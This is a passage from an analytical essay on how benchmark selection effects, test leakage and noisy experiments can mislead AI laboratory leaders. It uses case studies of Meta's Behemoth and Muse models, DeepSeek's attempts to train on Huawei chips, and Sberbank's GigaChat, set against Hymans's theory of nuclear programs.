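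Those margins, about 20 points either way, imply a standard deviation (the typical size of the random error) of about 10 points. By this rough estimate, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average until new votes corrected it. This is more than LMArena's estimate but far less than 100 points. Luck of that size probably can't explain Maverick's fall from second to 32nd place, which happened mainly because Meta had published the score of a different model.

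Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several of the critics worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena is right that private testing can help a developer find a better model, as well as one that scored higher by luck. It also accepted part of the criticism and promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the new model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

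Developers can also train a model to suit the test. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from LMArena and scored them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 similar questions. Raising the share of this data from zero to 70 percent increased the models' win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while results on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the gain on the real leaderboard could differ.

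### Leaked test questions

Benchmark questions are usually public, so they can end up in the text that models train on. A model may then remember the answer to a question without being able to solve a similar one. If a share f of the questions has leaked, and the model answers all of those correctly, then:

reported score = f + (1 − f) × score on new questions

If half the questions have leaked, a model that can solve 50 percent of new problems would score 75 percent. This is an upper limit, because models do not remember every question they have seen.

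*MathArena* (2025) tests models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems appear, before any model can have trained on them. It found strong signs that problems from AIME 2024, an American school competition that many developers had used as a benchmark, had leaked into training data. The best models still did impressively on hard new problems, so leakage explained only part of their apparent ability.

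OpenAI found a similar problem in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which IQuestLab had made its claim. It used GPT-5 to question other models about the benchmark. According to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI abandons SWE-bench Verified*, every leading model tested could reproduce a human programmer's solution or details of a task it should not have seen. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact fix for one bug after a small hint. Some of the benchmark's checks also wrongly rejected good solutions, so its scores could be too low as well as too high.

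Such leaks can happen without dishonesty, because the solutions are in public code that developers have good reasons to train on. They also mislead the developers themselves. Several experiments in 2025 seemed to show that rewarding a model at random could improve its mathematics. The effect was common in Qwen2.5, which had probably seen many of the test questions during pretraining, but rare in Llama models. Researchers who worked only with Qwen2.5 could have repeated the experiment many times and reached the same wrong conclusion about the training method.

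### False successes inside a laboratory

A laboratory's leaders have much better access than outsiders, but cheap experiments also give their staff more chances to find a success that isn't real. Suppose a team tries 100 changes to a model, none of which makes any difference. It trains the model once with each change. The scores still vary at random, because each run starts from different parameters or reads its text in a different order. Let Φ(x) be the chance that one result is less than x standard deviations better than no effect. Then:

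chance that the best of n results is below x = Φ(x)^n

For 100 changes, this chance is one-half when x is about 2.46. On average, the best of the 100 will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than no change, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. If the team tried only one change, luck alone would produce a lead of at least 2.5 standard deviations about once in 160 attempts. A manager who sees only the best result and doesn't know how many changes were tried will find it much too convincing.

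The error can be large compared with the gains laboratories seek. Magnusson and colleagues measured standard deviations as high as 2 percentage points. At that level, the best of 100 useless changes would appear to raise a benchmark score by about 5 points.

Some ways of searching are less vulnerable. Suppose an AI agent keeps a change only if its score beats the best score so far. Each lucky result then makes the next one harder to achieve. If all 700 changes in a search were useless, the number the agent kept would average:

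1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in a search of that length, so luck can't explain them all, though a few could still be worthless.

Real improvements also look larger than they are when a team reports the best of many. Let T be the standard deviation of the changes' true effects and S the standard deviation of the noise. If both follow the usual bell curve and the average change has no effect, then:

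expected true gain = measured gain × T² / (T² + S²)

If T is half of S, the expected true gain is a fifth of the measured gain, so a change that seems to add 5 points probably adds about 1.

Repeating the experiment with new random starting points, called seeds, reduces this problem. Averaging four runs halves the noise. Repeating only the promising results usually takes less computing. Of 100 useless changes, about 2.3 will lead by more than two standard deviations the first time. If the team retests those by the same standard, only about 0.05 will pass both times. The retests add two or three runs, which take about a quarter of an hour in Karpathy's setup. A weapons program with six explosive tests in its whole history could not check its results this way.

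Repetition doesn't help if every run contains the same mistake. Many claims about new optimizers, for example, relied on comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Running a hundred seeds with the same poor settings would only have measured the false advantage more precisely. The ETH Zurich critique described a similar problem with K2 Think, whose developers had run a rival model at medium reasoning effort instead of the highest level. To avoid this, a team has to put as much effort into tuning the old method as the new one.

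Such comparisons may be unfair because of incentives as well as carelessness. *Questionable practices ML* points out that good results help researchers publish and help companies attract investors and users. It lists ways to inflate results, including letting test questions leak into training data, weakening the rival models used for comparison, choosing the most favorable settings after many attempts, and making broad claims from narrow tests. Staff who want more compute or a promotion have similar reasons to exaggerate to their own managers.

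Held-out data, which the team doesn't use during development, can show that a score depends on leaked questions or on choices that suit only one test. It becomes less useful with repeated use, because a team that checks 100 versions against the same held-out questions and keeps the best is selecting for luck again. New questions avoid this but take work to write, and someone other than the people who trained the model should choose them.

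The last check is to repeat the experiment with a larger model, because a real improvement may shrink in larger models, as the best optimizers' advantage over AdamW did. This check costs the most, so a laboratory can afford it only for changes that have passed the cheaper ones.

### What secrecy removes

Public exposure of inflated claims depends more on access than on the speed of experiments. If a government or company kept an AI program secret, outsiders could not examine its model weights, service or test records, so they could not refute its claims. The program might run thousands of experiments a week without correcting what the public believed.

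The leaders of an AI project could check a finished model quickly by giving it to a separate team with new questions, and could have a useful answer within days. Nuclear claims have often been harder to settle. Richter's claim lasted eighteen months, and India's 1998 claim was still in dispute after eleven years. But the AI leaders would have to set up the separate team themselves. If the staff who built the model also chose the questions, ran the tests and wrote the report, a false claim could last until someone else tried to use the model.

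A promise about the next model would be harder to check, because no team can test a model that doesn't exist yet. The leaders would have to judge the promise from small experiments. They would need to see the failed experiments as well as the successful ones, and in a secret program no outsider could tell them that some were missing.

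## Does fast feedback correct bad management?

A laboratory's leaders can find out within days that a model is poor, but this helps only if they then change how they run the laboratory. Optimists argue that they will. AI teams measure their models constantly, so the results show when a team is falling behind. Competitors keep releasing models, and anyone at the laboratory can ask a rival's model the same questions and compare the answers. A leader who sees a gap can replace a method or a manager and have a new model within months. By contrast, Saddam Hussein's scientists decided which results he saw, other countries kept their nuclear work secret, and a new enrichment method took years to build.

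Managers can defeat this process at every stage. They can choose a flattering measure, as Meta did with its leaderboard entry for Llama 4, or compare a new model only with the company's previous one. If they punish people who report bad results, the staff who run the tests will learn what to leave out. They can also keep the results within the team that built the model, so nobody who is both competent and independent sees them.

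Favoritism in allocating compute is harder to notice. Suppose a team doubts the laboratory's standard method and would find the flaw in 50 weeks on average if it could make one small run a week. If the director dislikes the team's approach and gives it a tenth of that compute, the team can make only one run every ten weeks and will need almost ten years on average. Meanwhile the standard method will seem better, partly because it is the only one that has been tested properly.

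### Meta, 2025 to 2026

Meta planned Behemoth as the most powerful of its Llama 4 models and at first scheduled it internally for April 2025, the month of its first AI conference for developers. It released two smaller models that month instead. According to Nusca's *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025), the date slipped to June and then, by mid-May, to the autumn or later. *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (Dow Jones, 2025) reports that engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly and that staff questioned whether it was enough of an advance to release.

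Small experiments could probably have caught some of the faults earlier. *Meta Superintelligence*, a SemiAnalysis post-mortem (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), says that Meta put some design choices into the model without proper ablations, which compare versions of a model trained with and without one feature. Staff were pursuing competing research directions, and there was too little leadership to choose between them.

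One suspected fault was in the attention layers. The computation required for ordinary attention grows with the square of the text's length. To reduce it, Meta divided the text into fixed blocks, and in many layers a token could draw only on its own block. For a text four blocks long, this cuts the attention computation in those layers to about a quarter. But a model that reasons at length soon passes the end of a block and loses direct access to its earlier steps. Patel and colleagues believe that Meta lacked the tests on long texts that would have revealed the problem.

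In the middle of the full-scale run, staff also changed how the model assigned tokens to its specialized parts, which left it worse than a model trained the new way from the start. During the same run, they switched to text from the company's own web crawler and struggled to clean it because they had never tried their procedures at that scale. These are an outside firm's inferences about a private project, but they are consistent with the delay.

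In June 2025, about two months after the Llama 4 release, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the company buy 49 percent of Scale AI, which supplies training data, for $14.3 billion. Meta also hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) describes pay offers to rivals' researchers that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

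The reorganization also interrupted testing. Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*, which quotes a New York Times report from July, says Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because of poor internal results. Once the company announced the new unit, the teams working on Behemoth stopped running new tests. By 19 August, about four months after the missed April release, Wang's team had abandoned the model and begun another from scratch, according to Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again*.

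Building a replacement took longer. In March 2026 Meta postponed its next model, Avocado, after internal tests. A source told Reuters that Avocado performed between Google's Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 (*Meta pushes AI model ‘Avocado’ rollout to May or later, NYT reports*, 2026). Meta's leaders even discussed licensing Gemini for a time, according to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*. This episode fits the optimistic argument well. Meta compared its model with competitors' and acted on an unwelcome result before release, whereas a year earlier it had promoted Llama 4 with another model's score.

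Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Its *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says that staff had spent nine months rebuilding their pretraining methods and had checked the new ones by fitting a scaling law to a series of small models. They concluded that they could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. Maverick was a weak model to compare with, and Meta admitted that Muse Spark had gaps in coding and in long tasks for agents. Muse Spark scored 89.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, while the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored between 92.7 and 94.3 percent.

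Outside analysts were less impressed. In *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, another SemiAnalysis report, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) found that Muse Spark trailed two Chinese models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. They did not expect Meta to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI before the end of 2026.

In October Meta released its next models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and claimed leading results on tasks for agents. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares scores on tasks that the company had targeted in training with scores on tasks it had not. Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted tasks than Meta would have expected from the earlier Muse Spark 1.3. Such a comparison makes it harder for a team to present gains on a few well-practiced benchmarks as general progress, although Meta chose both sets of tasks itself. In November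 Artificial Analysis scored Muse Wonder at 44 on its Intelligence Index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Nineteen months after Llama 4, Meta had recovered from that model's failure but was still well behind Anthropic.

Competition seems to have done more than internal measurements to force the reorganization. The internal results stopped Behemoth's release, but Patel and colleagues say the real wake-up call was losing Meta's lead in open models to DeepSeek. Public criticism of Llama 4 also mattered. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun said that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organization. LeCun also described a wave of departures, but these seem to have resulted from the upheaval more than they caused it.

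Zuckerberg could act quickly because he controls 61 percent of Meta's shareholder votes while owning 13 percent of the company, according to Fortune. That control would also have made him very hard to overrule if he had kept believing in Behemoth.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's chips

Political pressure affected an engineering decision at DeepSeek, a private Chinese company. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the authorities encouraged it to use Ascend chips from China's Huawei instead of chips from the American company Nvidia. Citing three people familiar with the matter, Olcott and Wu (2025) report in *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips* that DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems when it tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips.

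DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on Huawei chips, even with Huawei engineers on site, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. It returned to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's for inference (running a finished model), which is less demanding. DeepSeek missed its planned May launch of R2.

The measurements forced this change. A team whose training runs keep failing knows it immediately and can't make the model look finished by choosing a different benchmark. Everything from the official encouragement to the retreat happened between January and 14 August, when the Financial Times published its report. Libya, by contrast, had its centrifuge equipment for six years and made almost no progress.

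However, the retreat may not have corrected a management mistake. The officials wanted China to depend less on American chips, and they may have been willing to accept a delayed model to achieve that. Published accounts say they encouraged DeepSeek, which is weaker than an order. The company could also return to Nvidia hardware, which it had used to build R1.

The policy continued after the failure. In April 2026 DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two versions, Pro and the smaller Flash. Huawei said DeepSeek had used its chips for part of Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, but DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia's. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* reports that an unnamed American official had said DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips despite export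 rules.

Huawei's chips were then used for harder work. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, reports that a team including Huawei had used at least 1,000 Ascend chips for a later stage of training the 1.6-trillion-parameter Pro model. This information came from the Shenzhen city government, which had an interest in the project's success. By November DeepSeek was planning to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the newer Ascend 950 as the main training chip.

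A careful engineering team would introduce an unproven chip in roughly this order, starting with the easiest work. DeepSeek would have followed much the same order if it had given way gradually to continued pressure from officials. In either case, the failed runs of 2025 changed the timetable but did not end the attempt.

### Sberbank's GigaChat

Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank, develops GigaChat, an AI model with published scores. IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* calls GigaChat the only technically "sovereign" Russian AI, although its developers acknowledged that China's DeepSeek V3 had inspired it.

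Sberbank preferred not to compare GigaChat with rival models, but outsiders could see by January 2025 at the latest that it was behind. Dubow (2025) pointed out that GigaChat MAX could hold 131,000 tokens of a conversation in memory, while Gemini 1.5, from a generation Google had already replaced, could hold 2 million.

The developers of GigaChat later published a comparison with foreign models on MERA, a set of tests in Russian that should have favored a Russian model. *Import AI 417*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that GigaChat 2 Max scored 0.67 and came sixth, behind models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek and Gemini 1.5 Pro (Clark, 2025).

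By September 2026, Sberbank's head, German Gref, had said publicly that Russian models trailed Chinese ones by about six months and that he feared the gap would last, according to Говорит Москва's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*. BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026) reports that Yandex, another large Russian developer, also acknowledged that Russia was behind.

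In October Anton Frolov, who leads Sberbank's work on generative AI, estimated that Russia was about six months behind Chinese models and twelve months behind the best American ones. He called this a fairly good result for the country (Фещук, 2026, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*). His estimate may understate the gap. GigaChat failed some rather basic tasks when the newspaper Novaya Gazeta tested it, and developers told The Bell that Russia was about a generation and a half behind (*How Russia is losing the AI race*).

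Bad news therefore reached the public in Russia, unlike the warning that Iraq's nuclear commissioners kept from Saddam in April 1987. But Frolov mainly blamed poor access to advanced chips, which he said Americans had monopolized. This explanation may be correct, but it is also safe to give a government because it blames foreigners.

Some leaders responded by proposing other measures of success. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of the presidential administration, said that how people used a model was much more important. Alexander Vedyakhin, a senior Sberbank executive, told Bryanski and Fabrichnaya of Reuters that the company's sovereign AI for developing countries would at first be slower than its rivals and "not as smart", but would "align with your values". Some customers may well want that, but agreement with their values is much harder to score than mathematics.

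The Russian government also plans to give preference to domestic models. *Шадаев* (Церковный, 2026) reports that the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, expects at least two sovereign models to be registered in spring 2027, and that schools, health services and government bodies should give priority to registered models. A hospital with such instructions can't easily pressure a weak developer by switching to a better foreign product. Two Russian companies with more freedom, T-Bank and the telecommunications firm MTS, built their models on China's Qwen.

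Kiselev (2026) argues in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* that a country invariably stagnates technologically when a small circle holds political power. This is close to Hymans's theory, but Russia's shortages could also cause stagnation. IntelliNews attributes Russia's lag mainly to a lack of computing capacity, suitable chips and investment. Gref said that success now goes to whoever can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a great deal of computing capacity. Even small experiments are inexpensive only for a laboratory that already has the chips.

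Some of these shortages have political causes. Western governments restricted chip exports because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and The Bell describes skilled staff leaving and censorship so strict that GigaChat is unusable. A ruler can therefore damage an AI program through decisions about war and speech without interfering in a training run.

China complicates any simple claim about concentrated power. Like Russia, it is an authoritarian state under American chip restrictions, yet Russian companies build on Chinese models. Chinese developers compete with one another, but they also have far more money and engineers than Russian developers, so comparing the two countries doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

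### Other reasons for fast and slow recoveries

Meta and DeepSeek have users who can switch to a competitor. Meta also has investors, and its shares fell 2 percent on the news of Behemoth's delay and rose about 4 percent when it launched Muse Wonder, according to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A state monopoly may have no such users or investors, so the two companies' quick changes of course are weak evidence that feedback alone would correct bad management there. A government can create some competition, as South Korea did when it sponsored several companies and then eliminated Naver from the competition.

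Money also made Meta's correction easier. The company planned $115 billion to $135 billion of capital spending for 2026, and it could afford to discard a finished model and hire a new team. A poorer laboratory might have recognized the same faults just as quickly but lacked the money to fix them.

Slow recovery is poor evidence of bad management. OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed nearly flat for about two years while the company remained one of the leaders in AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine laboratories in ten are well run, and that a well-run laboratory has a 20 percent chance of a long stall while a badly run one has a 60 percent chance. Then:

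share of stalled laboratories that are well run = (0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 75%

How a laboratory works is better evidence of bad management than the length of the stall, but it can also mislead. Skipped ablations look like bad management, yet successful laboratories also make basic measurement errors. Patel and colleagues say that OpenAI discovered during the GPT-4.5 run that some of its private test code had come from public sources, so the model had memorized answers it seemed to have worked out.

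The known cases are also a biased sample. Outsiders learned about Behemoth and R2 because people inside or close to the companies talked to reporters. Laboratories whose staff were too frightened to talk would be less likely to appear in the sample, and those are the laboratories most likely to resemble Iraq's nuclear program.

### Where Hymans's theory still applies

In Hymans's theory, rulers who interfere and govern by fear destroy the commitment of skilled staff, and the work stalls. Fast experiments mainly affect a different part of the problem, which is that the ruler doesn't know the work is failing. The head of an AI program can try a model personally, have independent staff test it, or compare it with a competitor's, and so has much less excuse for not knowing than Saddam had.

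Frightened staff can still mislead their leaders by hiding bad results and showing only the luckiest of many experiments. Independent tests would counter this, but a leader who punishes bad news may not want them.

Frequent results may even make interference worse. Suppose a sound team reports one score a week and the scores vary only by chance, following the usual bell curve. The chance that at least one of the year's 52 scores falls more than two standard deviations below average is:

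1 − 0.977^52 ≈ 0.70

A ruler who dismissed the team's head after any such result would probably lose a good manager within a year. If the team reported only one result a year, the chance of losing one that year would be about 2 percent. Leaders benefit from fast feedback only if they can wait for repeated results and leave the technical response to people who understand it.

A drop in morale is also hard to detect from a model's scores. Kan and colleagues report that Meta began recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements, and such recordings can be used to make training tasks. After staff objected, the company strengthened privacy protections and let them pause the recording for 30 minutes. Meta also hired three computing specialists from OpenAI, one of whom soon quit because of the culture in Meta's infrastructure organization. These troubles are minor compared with those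 of Iraq's scientists, but they could slow the work well before benchmark scores showed any effect.

AI researchers can often leave, which Jafar's staff could not easily do. At a company, the risk of losing them to a competitor gives managers a reason to treat them well. In a state program, their leaving may do nothing more than remove the people best able to fix it. One source told The Bell that skilled specialists could live very well in Russia but would find more money and professional satisfaction in the West.
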